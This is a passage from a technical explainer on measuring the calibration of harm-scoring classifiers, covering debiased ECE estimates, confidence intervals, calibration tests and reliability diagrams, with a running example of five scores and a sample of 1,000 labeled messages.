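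Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on simulated forecasts with a known reliability of 0.034. Across 100 samples of 250 forecasts, the plug-in estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012 on average, which is within the range that chance would produce in 100 samples. But individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.012, so removing the bias reduced the mean squared error by only about 5%.

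The correction matters more when the forecasts are nearly calibrated. Siegert also analyzed ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, sorted into ten bins. The plug-in reliability was 0.0009 and the corrected value was 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. So even with more than 3,500 forecasts of a fairly common event, more than half of the apparent miscalibration was bias, and the rest could easily have been chance.

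A debiased estimate can be negative, although true reliability can't be. For a calibrated classifier, the estimates average zero, so some must be negative unless all are exactly zero. Siegert applies only as much of the correction as keeps all three terms within their possible ranges. This is sensible for presenting a single result, but it brings back some of the upward bias, so it is better to keep the negative values when averaging estimates over several datasets.

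### Correcting ECE itself

The same subtraction doesn't work for absolute gaps, so Kumar and colleagues propose a simulation. They treat the observed harmful fractions as the true ones, draw new fractions around them with the appropriate amount of noise, and subtract the average rise in ECE from the original ECE. For the 100 messages above, the simulated ECE averages about 8.7%, so the debiased ECE is 8.0 − 0.7 = 7.3%.

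This correction is usually too small for a well-calibrated classifier, because the simulation starts from gaps that already contain noise. Under the normal approximation, if the true gaps are all zero, the simulated ECE is on average √2 times the original, so subtracting the increase removes only 41% of the noise floor. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it, although it came closer to the true value than the ordinary ECE in their tests on image classifiers. The squared version has a stronger theoretical basis.

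### Why debiasing helps most with many bins

Kumar and colleagues worked out how many labels each estimate needs. Their theorems cover a classifier with B possible scores, each with a probability of at least 1/(2B), and a squared calibration error of E². The goal is an estimate between half and one and a half times E², with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels that suffices is proportional to

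- B/E² for the plug-in estimate
- √B/E² for the debiased estimate.

With 100 possible scores and a root-mean-square error of 5%, for example, B/E² is 40,000 and √B/E² is 4,000. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so these figures aren't label counts, but they show how much the debiased estimate can reduce the number of labels needed. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the plug-in estimate can need on the order of B/E² labels, so the difference isn't just due to a weak proof.

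The explanation lies in what each estimate multiplies together. Write d for a message's label minus its score. The plug-in squared gap in a bin is the square of the average d, which is an average of products over all pairs of messages, including each message paired with itself. Those self-pairs give d², which is never negative, and they are the source of the bias. The debiased estimate is algebraically the same as using only pairs of different messages:

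debiased squared gap = Σ dᵢdⱼ / (n(n − 1)), for i ≠ j.

If the score is right, the product of two different messages' d values averages zero. Some bins' totals will be positive by chance and others negative, so the errors partly cancel across bins. The sum of B such errors grows like √B, while the sum of B biases grows like B. Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE uses the same principle by multiplying neighboring examples' differences.

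Suppose a calibrated classifier has 100 bins with ten labels each, and p(1 − p) is 0.16 in every bin. The plug-in estimate has a bias of 100 × 0.16/1,000 = 0.016. The debiased estimate has no bias and a standard deviation of about 0.0024, so its typical error is about one-seventh of the plug-in estimate's. With five bins, the plug-in estimate's typical error is less than twice the debiased estimate's.

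Kipnis finds the same square root in a related testing problem, where the strength of the evidence for miscalibration is proportional to the number of labeled examples divided by the square root of the number of bins. Using four times as many bins therefore takes only twice as many labeled examples to get equally strong evidence, provided the extra bins don't change the size of the calibration error.

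To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues used 3,000 CIFAR-10 images to recalibrate VGG16 and sort its outputs into bins, separately for each of the ten classes. They treated another 7,000 images as the whole population, so they knew the true value. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes and compared the two estimates. The results fit the theory. With 100 bins per class, the debiased estimate was much closer to the truth, especially in small samples. With ten bins the results were mixed, although the debiased estimate avoided the worst errors.

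The goal of a further experiment was to find the best classifier that could confidently be said to have a calibration error below 1.5%. The debiased estimate allowed 100 bins, while the plug-in estimate allowed only 15, which led to a 13% higher Brier score. The debiased estimate helps much less when a classifier has few distinct scores.

### Skewed scores and bins with one label

With five possible scores, the theorems require each score to have a probability of at least 1/(2 × 5) = 10%. In the running example, only the score of 0.001 meets this requirement, and the score of 0.9 falls short by a factor of 80.

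Kumar and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which depends on the rarest score. It applies once that score's expected number of labels exceeds 12 ln(2B/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With B = 5 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 64 labels. Only one message in 800 scores 0.9, so a random sample would need about 51,000 labels. Even then, the bound allows an error of about 0.0026, more than three times the faulty version's true reliability term.

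Equal-mass bins satisfy the condition almost automatically. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimate with these bins was the least biased for perfectly calibrated models, among the methods that also worked in realistic cases. For the realistic, miscalibrated models, their own rule for choosing the number of bins had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimate, mainly because it did better in small samples. But with 15 equal-mass bins, errors in the running example's alarms can cancel out, and the debiased estimate can't recover them.

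Giving each score its own bin avoids the cancellation but leaves some bins almost empty. In a random sample of 1,000 messages from the running example, there is a 29% chance that none scores 0.9 and a 36% chance that exactly one does. The correction divides by n − 1, so it is undefined for a bin with only one label. Ferro and Fricker's formula, as Siegert presents it, leaves such bins uncorrected, so some bias remains. The bias is small here, about 0.00003 for the calibrated version and 0.00009 for the faulty one. Ferro and Fricker show that no estimate can remove it completely.

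The larger problem is that so much depends on that single label. One example is a sample from the calibrated version whose composition is as close to expected as whole numbers allow.

| Score | Labels | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The plug-in reliability is 0.00004 and the correction is 0.00039, so the debiased estimate is −0.00035. If the one message scored 0.9 were harmless rather than harmful, it would add 0.81/1,000 to the sum instead of 0.01/1,000, and the estimate would be +0.00045. Changing that one label moves the estimate by 0.0008, which equals the entire reliability term of the faulty version.

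Over many samples of 1,000 messages, the debiased estimate averages about zero for the calibrated version, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. For the faulty version it averages about 0.0009, with a standard deviation of 0.0010. The averages are nearly right, but an estimate from a single sample isn't enough to distinguish the two versions reliably.

A direct calculation of the variance shows that the operator would need about 18,000 random labels for the debiased estimate to be within 50% of the faulty version's true value in 95% of samples. Only about 180 of those labels would be for alarms. The plug-in estimate needs almost the same number of labels, because its bias at that sample size is only 0.00003. With so few possible scores and such rare alarms, most of the labels are needed to reduce noise, which debiasing doesn't remove.

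## Confidence intervals and tests for calibration error

An estimate of calibration error needs a confidence interval to show how far off it could be, but the usual method of building one fails for calibration error, especially when a classifier is nearly calibrated. The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. For most averages, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of samples.

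### Why the usual interval fails

Calibration error can't be negative, so a symmetric interval around a small estimate includes impossible values. Plug-in ECE is also too high on average, which shifts the interval upward. The hardest problem is that the sampling error follows a different distribution depending on whether the classifier is calibrated.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler problem. Suppose an analyst estimates θ² by squaring the average of n measurements, each with mean θ and standard deviation 1. If θ is zero, the estimate can only be too high, typically by about 1/n. Otherwise it is roughly normal around θ², with a standard deviation of about 2|θ|/√n. With 10,000 measurements, the typical error is about 0.0001 if θ is 0 and 0.01 if θ is 0.5. To choose the right formula, the analyst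 has to know whether θ is zero, which is often what they want to find out.

Absolute gaps have a similar problem because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs large-sample intervals for the average absolute gap and notes that the problem can arise even if a classifier is calibrated on only part of the population. It could therefore affect the faulty classifier in the running example, which is calibrated on 99% of its traffic.

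### How the bootstrap adds noise twice

Many analysts use the bootstrap when they have no formula for an interval. They resample the labeled examples with replacement many times, compute ECE for each sample, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the values. The method treats the observed calibration gaps as the true ones, although they already contain noise.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, give a formula for how noise inflates an absolute gap. If the true gap is e and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the estimated absolute gap is on average

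σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e × (2Φ(e/σ) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 1 percentage point has an average estimate of 2.5 points, while at another score a gap of 4.5 points has an average estimate of 4.7. They warn that small subgroups can therefore look worse calibrated than large ones when the true errors are equal.

When e is zero, the formula reduces to 0.80σ, which produces the noise floor. A bootstrap sample adds a second round of noise, which raises this average by a factor of √2, as in the simulated correction of ECE in the previous section. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 labels and 15 bins, the noise floor was 3.9%, so the bootstrap values average about 5.5%. Under the same assumptions, a typical 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 3.7% to 7.4%, which excludes the true error of zero.

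The debiased estimate doesn't fully solve this. It avoids bias by never pairing a message with itself, but a bootstrap sample contains many messages more than once, so copies of the same message form pairs and bring the bias back.

### An interval for squared calibration error

Sun and colleagues start from the debiased estimate of the previous section but ignore bins with only one label. Their statistic, T, estimates the squared calibration error.

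The standard error of T depends on whether the classifier is calibrated. If it is, applying the paper's formula to harm probabilities with B equal-width bins gives a standard error of √(B/15)/n, or 1/n with 15 bins. If the classifier is miscalibrated, the standard error is σ₁/√n, where σ₁² is the variance of the squared gap plus four times the average of gap² × p(1 − p).

The upper end of a 95% interval is T plus 1.96 of the second kind of standard error. The lower end is T minus between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors, depending on how close T is to zero, and is never below zero. Zero itself follows a separate rule and is included only if T is less than 1.645 times the standard error for a calibrated classifier. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for the root-mean-square calibration error.

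For example, suppose 1,000 labels in 15 bins give T = 0.0025 and an estimated σ₁ of 0.04, the value a steady 5-point gap would produce if p(1 − p) averaged 0.16. The interval runs from 2.0% to 7.1%. It excludes zero because T is above 0.0016. If T were 0.001 and σ₁ were correspondingly smaller, the interval would run from 0 to 5.1%.

The method requires the gap to change smoothly with the score. Two scores that differ by x must have gaps that differ by at most Lxˢ, for some constants L and s, with s no greater than 1. When s = 1, the number of bins must grow faster than the fourth root of n but more slowly than n. With too few bins, errors cancel inside them, and the interval covers the binned error instead of the true one. The scores must also cover the range from 0 to 1, with many labels in every bin. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the running example falls far short of this, since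 only about ten score 0.5 or more.

Sun and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of many levels of miscalibration. Even with 100 labels, their intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. Two other general methods were reliable but gave much wider intervals. The results were similar with 1,000 labels, except that coverage fell short when most scores were near one end of the range and there were only ten bins, which matters for safety classifiers.

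On real data, the intervals were narrow when the error was large. For a classifier of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the estimated calibration error after temperature scaling was 5.2%, with a 90% interval of 4.3% to 6.0%. For one CIFAR-10 model, the interval extended down to zero but excluded zero itself, which is evidence of some miscalibration, though the error may be tiny.

For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for calibration error was 3.0% to 11.3%, while the proposed interval was 0 to 8.3%. Only the bootstrap interval excludes zero and so gives evidence of miscalibration. The model's true error is unknown, but the simulation results support the proposed interval.

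Sun and colleagues also tested four language models that stated their confidence on 100 business ethics questions. Their ordinary ECEs with 20 bins were 37%, 14%, 9% and 7%, and only the first model's miscalibration was statistically significant. With 100 labels spread evenly over 20 bins, the noise floor would be about 14%. Stated confidences usually cluster in fewer bins, which lowers the floor, but the last three values are still weak evidence of miscalibration.

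### Testing calibration by simulating labels

An analyst who only wants to know whether the classifier is miscalibrated can use a simpler method. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes an earlier test that simulates how a calibration estimate would vary if the classifier were calibrated.

1. Compute the ECE of the labeled sample.
2. Keep the scores, but replace every label with a random one that is harmful with probability equal to the score.
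3. Compute the ECE of the simulated sample, using the same bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Find the fraction of simulated ECEs that are at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value, and a common convention is to report miscalibration if it is below 0.05.

The simulated classifier is calibrated by construction, so the comparison already accounts for the noise floor. The test is valid for small samples and rare harm, as long as the labels are independent.

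The classifier had an ECE of 8% on the 100 labeled messages from the first section. If every message has its bin's mean score, a calibrated classifier would have an ECE of 8% or more about 7% of the time. The result therefore just misses the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, even though the ECE looks large.

A high p-value may only mean that the sample is too small. With 1,000 random labels from the faulty running example, this test would detect the fault only about a quarter of the time. It also can't detect errors that cancel inside a bin, because it uses only the binned ECE.

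Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by testing their rankECE statistic. One version of their test limits false alarms at any sample size but detects only large gaps. With 1,000 evenly spread scores, its threshold is about 0.025, which a steady gap reaches at around 16 points. A large-sample approximation lowers this to about 10 points. The 15-bin statistic of Sun and colleagues needs a gap of only about 4 points, largely because it compares all the messages in a bin instead of just neighbors.

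### Testing each score against its bin

*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) combines many small tests into one measure, the test-based calibration error (TCE). For each message, a binomial test checks whether the labels in its bin are consistent with its score. The TCE is the percentage of messages whose scores fail this test. In absolute terms, 0.0001 and 0.01 differ by about as much as 0.49 and 0.50, but under the test the first gap can be much stronger evidence of error.

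TCE measures how common detectable errors are, not how large they are. With unlimited labels and a separate bin for each score, the faulty running example would fail the test on its alarms, which are 1% of messages. Each correct score would also fail in up to 5% of samples, because Matsubara and colleagues don't correct for multiple tests. The average TCE would be about 6%, compared with about 5% for the calibrated version.

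Wide bins cause a different problem, because the test compares each score with the average frequency of harmful messages across the whole bin. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 messages scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, all in one bin. About half the messages will be harmful, and the test will reject the 69% of scores that are more than about 0.03 from that fraction. With 10,000 messages, it would reject about 90%. Matsubara and colleagues choose bins to reduce estimation error and limit their size, but a TCE is still hard to interpret without knowing the bins and the number of labels.

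### Tests on cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a test that needs no bins. It sorts the messages by score and keeps a running total of (label − score)/n. If the classifier is calibrated, the total fluctuates randomly around zero. If scores in some range are consistently too high, the total falls steadily across that range. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the total's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is the difference between its highest and lowest points, counting the starting value of zero.

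For a calibrated classifier with many labels, these statistics average about 1.25 and 1.60 times

σₙ = √(Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)) / n.

*Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) covers their use in significance tests, including tests on unequally weighted examples. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) replaces ECE with the Kuiper statistic because the Kuiper statistic is reliable in finite samples. Lane notes that avoiding arbitrary choices is an advantage when regulators use a metric to check compliance.

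The Kuiper statistic is also the largest net error over any range of scores, so it detects long runs of errors in the same direction well. In an earlier variant of the faulty running example, extra harmful messages at a score of 0.1 exactly offset the shortfall among the alarms, so 15 equal-mass bins showed no error. The running total would rise by 0.275% and then fall back, so the Kuiper statistic would reveal the problem, given enough labels. But it would measure only half of the true calibration error, 0.55%, and it would miss even more if overestimates and underestimates alternated rapidly.

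Avoiding bins doesn't make up for a shortage of labels. With 1,000 random labels from the running example, σₙ is 0.25%, and the Kuiper statistic has to exceed about 2.5 times that, or 0.64%, to be significant at the 5% level. The statistic's true value for the original faulty version is 0.275%, and the threshold doesn't fall that low until the sample has about 5,400 labels.

### Detecting an error, failing to detect one, and bounding it

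A test can support the claim that a classifier is miscalibrated. If the test finds nothing, the analyst can say only that they detected no miscalibration. To claim that the error is below some limit, they need a confidence interval whose upper end is below that limit. The table shows how the data can support one of these claims without supporting another when all messages score 0.5.

| Labels | Harmful | p-value | 95% interval for harm rate | Largest gap still plausible |
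|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.34 | 7% to 65% | 43 points |
| 100 | 48 | 0.76 | 38% to 58% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 480 | 0.22 | 45% to 51% | 5 points |
| 100,000 | 49,500 | 0.002 | 49.2% to 49.8% | 0.8 points |

The first three samples show no significant miscalibration, but they give very different bounds on the calibration error. In the faulty running example, only 25% of messages with a score of 0.5 are harmful, and the first sample is close to what that example would produce. The last sample provides the best evidence that the error is small, even though it shows clear miscalibration.

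The same applies to the calibration error of a whole classifier. The sample of 1,000 messages at the end of the previous section matched a calibrated classifier as closely as whole numbers allow, so no sensible test would detect miscalibration there. To get an upper bound on the calibration error, we can compute a 99% interval for the harm rate at each of the five scores, which gives at least 95% confidence that all five intervals contain the true rates. We then take the largest gap between score and harm rate that each interval allows and average these gaps, weighted by share of traffic.

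The resulting bound is 2.4%. The method is somewhat conservative, but the bound is almost nine times the faulty version's true calibration error and more than twice the error of a classifier that scores every message 0. About four fifths of the bound comes from the three low scores. Because so many messages get these scores, even a few unseen harmful ones per hundred would add up.

### What a bound requires when scores are continuous

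This calculation works because the running example has only five scores. With continuous scores, labels alone can't rule out the rapid alternation described earlier. Any useful upper bound on the true calibration error therefore requires an assumption about the harm rate or a change to the classifier.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) offers one method of each kind. The first assumes a limit on the harm rate's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1. If a higher score never means a lower chance of harm, this sum is at most 1. In theory, the slack in the bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

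The other method adds a little random noise to every score. Messages with the same new score then come from a range of old scores, which guarantees that the harm rate changes smoothly with the new score, whatever the original classifier. Halving the slack requires only eight times as many labels. Noise with a scale of 1/64 (about 0.016) barely affected how well three classifiers separated the two classes. Even so, Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million labels to bound the calibration error to within 0.01 to 0.02.

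Noise of this size would be a poor choice for the running example, where 90% of messages score 0.001. Scores can't go below zero, so the noise would raise those scores to an average of nearly 0.02. This alone would give the calibrated version a calibration error of more than 1.5%, several times the error of the faulty version. Less noise would add less error, but the bound would then require more labels.

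An operator could also round scores to a few fixed values and use the rounded scores in practice. The bound then needs no smoothness assumption, but it applies only to the rounded classifier, which may be less useful.

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose bounding a different quantity. They call a measure testable if one can reliably show from data that it is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. The true calibration error is actionable but, for continuous scores, not testable without assumptions. The distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which scores would have to change to become calibrated, is testable but not actionable. For example, if three quarters of messages are harmful, and the harmful ones all score just below 0.75 while the harmless ones score just above,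 the distance is tiny because moving every score to exactly 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated. But an operator who blocks messages scoring above 0.75 would block every harmless message and allow every harmful one.

Their own measure, cutoff calibration error, is the largest net error over any range of scores, and it is never larger than the true calibration error. Its sample estimate is the Kuiper statistic. The measure also puts an upper limit on the harm from bad thresholds. If the losses from a wrongful block and a missed harmful message add up to 1, no adjustment that keeps the scores in order can reduce the average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. For the faulty running example, this limit is 0.0055, and the avoidable loss at the threshold of 1/3 used earlier is only 0.0007.

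Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any population, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.71, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about five million labels. The estimate's chance error is usually far smaller than the margin, as σₙ indicates for a calibrated classifier. However, a tighter bound has to rely on large-sample approximations or more information about the scores.

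## Reliability diagrams drawn from few examples

A single figure for calibration error, even with a good confidence interval, doesn't show which scores are wrong or in which direction. Most papers show this with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the labeled messages into bins by score and plots a point for each bin, with its mean score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of its messages that are harmful on the vertical axis. With unlimited labels, a calibrated classifier's points would lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the scores in that bin are too high. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare four solar flare forecasts this way and find that the curves for two of them run below the diagonal, so those forecast probabilities were too high.

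The 100 labeled messages from the first section give three points: (0.05, 0.10), (0.50, 0.40) and (0.90, 0.70). A calibrated classifier could easily produce a similar diagram, because the points rest on only 60, 30 and 10 labels. The diagram is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's scores are too extreme and should be pulled toward the middle, even though the first point is above the diagonal and the other two are below it.

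### How far chance can move the curve

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much these curves vary. They took a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and generated random outcomes from the model's own predictions, so the model was calibrated by construction. They then drew 100 samples of 100 patients each and plotted a calibration curve for each sample. The curves range from about 0.6 to 1 at a predicted risk of 0.9, and from about 0 to 0.3 at predicted risks below 0.05. Someone who saw only one curve could conclude that the model badly overstates high risks or badly understates low ones.

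The curves vary so much at 0.9 because few patients have a risk that high. Riley and colleagues approximate the model's predicted risks with a beta distribution in their sample size calculations. Under that distribution, only four or five patients in 100 have a predicted risk between 0.85 and 0.95.

About 43 patients in each sample deteriorated, which is far more events than a safety classifier's operator would get from the same number of labels. A random sample of 100 messages from the running example contains one harmful message on average. Larger samples with common outcomes give better diagrams. Lane's diagram of 500 simulated examples in ten bins has roughly the same shape as the true curve.

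### An interval for each bin

A diagram is easier to judge if each point has a confidence interval. The simplest interval, the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in small bins. If a bin holds one message and it is harmful, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval avoids this. For n labels and an observed fraction ȳ, it is

(ȳ + z²/2n ± z√(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

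with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is more cautious. If h labels are harmful, its lower end is the harm rate at which h or more harmful labels would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which h or fewer would.

In the high bin of the worked example, 7 of 10 messages are harmful and the mean score is 0.9. Wilson's interval (40% to 89%) just excludes 0.9, while the exact interval (35% to 93%) includes it. The exact interval is safer here, because a bin with a true harm rate of 90% would have seven or fewer harmful messages out of ten about 7% of the time.

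These intervals apply to one bin at a time. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, warns that in a diagram with 100 bins, about five of the 95% intervals will miss the true value. With 15 bins, the chance that at least one misses is about 54%, if each misses 5% of the time. To be 95% confident in all the bins together, we need a higher confidence level for each interval, like the 99% used for the five scores in the previous section. With three bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%.

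| Bin | Mean score | Harmful | Exact 95% interval | Exact interval, all three bins together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 6 of 60 | 4% to 21% | 3% to 23% |
| Middle | 50% | 12 of 30 | 23% to 59% | 20% to 63% |
| High | 90% | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 29% to 96% |

Every interval includes its bin's mean score, so the apparent pattern of extreme scores may be chance. With 15 bins, the joint intervals, which must all hold at once, are about 50% wider than the separate ones. If 1,000 labels are split equally among those bins, a point near the middle of the diagram has a margin of 12 percentage points with a separate interval and 18 with a joint one.

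Some authors leave out the smallest bins. *CALIBER* (2026), which measures the confidence of language models, omits bins with fewer than 10 samples. This removes the noisiest points, but it would keep the high bin above, whose interval is almost 60 percentage points wide. In a random sample of 1,000 messages from the running example, the rule would almost always delete the point at 0.9, and more often than not the point at 0.5, which are the only scores at which the faulty version is wrong.

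### Consistency bars

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, propose bars that show where the points would probably fall if the classifier were calibrated. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function in the R package SpecsVerification, implements them. Like the simulation test in the previous section, it simulates labels from the scores, but it first redraws the scores at random, with replacement, so that the number of messages in each bin varies as it would in a new sample. It does this 500 times by default, and each bar covers the middle 95% of the simulated harmful fractions in its bin. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, proposes calculating the range instead of simulating it, using the Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of harmful messages when each message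 has its own probability of being harmful.

With bin sizes fixed for simplicity, the bars for the 100 messages run from 0% to 12%, 33% to 67%, and 70% to 100%. The observed fractions are 10%, 40%, and 70%, so the first two points are inside their bars and the third is at the lower edge of its bar.

A consistency bar surrounds the diagonal because it assumes the scores are right. A confidence interval makes no such assumption and surrounds the observed fraction, covering the harm rates that could plausibly have produced it. In the high bin, 7 harmful messages out of 10 falls within the bar, so a calibrated classifier might well have this result. But the confidence interval also includes a true harm rate of only 35% at this score. A point inside its bar is therefore weak evidence that the score is right, especially when the bar is long. With a single label at a score of 0.9, the bar runs from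 0% to 100%, so no label could fall outside it.

### Diagrams that choose their own bins

Neither kind of interval determines where the bins should go. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams differ drastically. Instead of equal-width bins, the paper uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises.

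To do the calculation, an analyst sorts the messages by score and writes down their labels, averaging the labels of any messages with the same score. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the analyst replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no value is higher than the next. If six messages in order of score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second and third become 0.5 each. That is higher than the 0 after them, so all three become 1/3. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. Each run of equal values acts as a bin, and the labels alone determine its edges, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram.

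Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the isotonic curve with several binning rules on simulated calibrated forecasts, in samples of 128 to 8,192. The isotonic curve was closest to the truth at every sample size. In other simulations, where the true curve was nearly flat, using very few bins did slightly better. The isotonic curve's typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size for scores that take only a few values, but only with the cube root for continuous scores.

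The method also assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. The faulty running example satisfies this, since its harm rates still rise from 0.1% to 45%. Even then, the ends of the curve can mislead. If the highest-scoring message is harmful, the curve ends at 1, whatever the true rate. Every message that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one gets an estimate of exactly 0.

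The uncertainty of an isotonic curve is harder to calculate than a bin's. The 2021 paper draws confidence bands by resampling and finds that their coverage is generally accurate in simulations. But Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, point out that resampling is theoretically unsound for isotonic regression, and build a band from exact binomial limits instead. If the harm rate never falls as the score rises, the rate at the lowest score in any run of neighboring messages is at most the run's average rate. An upper limit for the average is therefore also an upper limit for the rate at that score, and similar reasoning gives lower limits. The band uses the tightest limits from all runs, each calculated at a stricter confidence level so that the whole curve lies inside the band with at least 95% confidence.

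This guarantee holds at any sample size, but the band is too wide to be useful with fewer than 5,000 observations. With a million births, 8.1% of them of low birth weight, the band for one model shows that a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%. The 1,000-message sample from the running example has 4 harmful messages out of 9 at a score of 0.5, and 1 out of 1 at 0.9. The same method gives a band from 6% to 89% at 0.5 and from 10% to 100% at 0.9. Each range includes the harm rates of both the calibrated and the faulty versions at that score.

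### Plotting cumulative differences

Tygert's plots don't use bins. They sort messages from lowest score to highest and plot the running total of (label − score)/n, the quantity behind the cumulative tests in the previous section, against the fraction of messages counted so far. The slope shows the size of the miscalibration, so where scores are 25 percentage points too high, the slope is −0.25. The height of the line at a given score doesn't measure miscalibration there, because it includes errors from lower scores.

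A triangle at the left edge of the plot gives the scale of chance movements. Tygert makes its height one standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated classifier, while *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) makes it two. Chance alone can often make the total appear to drift steadily for short stretches, so Tygert advises readers to trust only long, steep slopes.

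In one simulated example with 100 observations, the binned diagrams were hard to read, but the cumulative plot still showed about the right amount of miscalibration at scores below 0.2 and above 0.8. It also showed that there was too little data to judge the scores in between. With 1,000 or 10,000 observations, both kinds of plot worked well. Tygert concludes that the choice between them may be a matter of preference, but Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues later recommended the cumulative plot as standard practice. In one of their examples, an image classifier was tested on 1,281,167 images and had a confidence of at least 0.97 on a third of them. Those images take up a third of the cumulative plot's width, compared with the last 3% of an ordinary diagram's, and the cumulative plot shows that their confidences are well calibrated.

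The same feature is a drawback for the running example, because only 1% of messages score 0.5 or 0.9. On a plot 10 cm wide, the faulty version's errors all occur in the last millimeter. With 1,000 randomly sampled messages labeled, the line is expected to drop there by barely more than the triangle's height.

### When almost all scores are near zero

The standard diagram has the opposite problem. On axes 10 cm long, 96% of the running example's traffic lies within 1 mm of the bottom left corner. Suppose 1% of messages with a score of 0.001 were harmful, ten times the predicted rate. This would add 8,100 harmful messages per million and nearly double the total, yet their point would rise by only 0.9 mm. The faulty version's point at 0.9 is 45 mm too low, although it represents only one message in 800.

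The position of the markers can also mislead. Silva Filho and colleagues show that a marker at the center of a bin, instead of at its mean score, can be off by half the bin's width. In the running example, the messages with scores from 0 up to but not including 0.1 have a mean score of 0.0016, but the center of that bin is 0.05. A marker at the center would make a calibrated classifier appear to overstate harm by a factor of about 30. Smoothing the curve doesn't help if it blends scores this close together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models' confidence, uses a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, which would merge scores of 0.001 and 0.01 almost completely.

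Plotting both axes in log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), spreads out the low scores. Calibrated points still lie on the diagonal, and the five scores of the running example are roughly evenly spaced. If these axes are 10 cm long and run from 0.001 to 0.9, the tenfold error at 0.001 moves the point 25 mm. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues take a simpler approach for their birth weight model and add a second panel that magnifies the predictions below 10%.

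Log-odds axes also have a drawback, because a bin with no harmful messages has log-odds of minus infinity and can't be plotted as a point. In a random sample of 1,000 messages from the calibrated running example, there is a 41% chance that no message with a score of 0.001 is harmful, and a 55% chance that no message with a score of 0.01 is. For such a bin, the analyst can draw the upper end of the confidence interval with an arrow pointing down, since leaving the bin out could hide most of the traffic.

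Stretching the axes also makes a point from one label look as reliable as a point from 900, so the diagram needs to show how many labels each point represents. Common ways to do this include larger markers for larger bins, a thicker line where scores are dense, and a histogram under the plot. In the running example, an ordinary histogram's bar for the score of 0.9 would be 1/720 as tall as the bar for 0.001, too short to see. Printing the counts avoids this problem, and if they include the number of harmful messages at each point, readers can calculate the intervals themselves. For the sample of 1,000 messages, the counts would be as follows.

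| Score | Log-odds | Labels | Harmful | Exact 95% interval for harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 900 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 60 | 1 | 0.04% to 9% |
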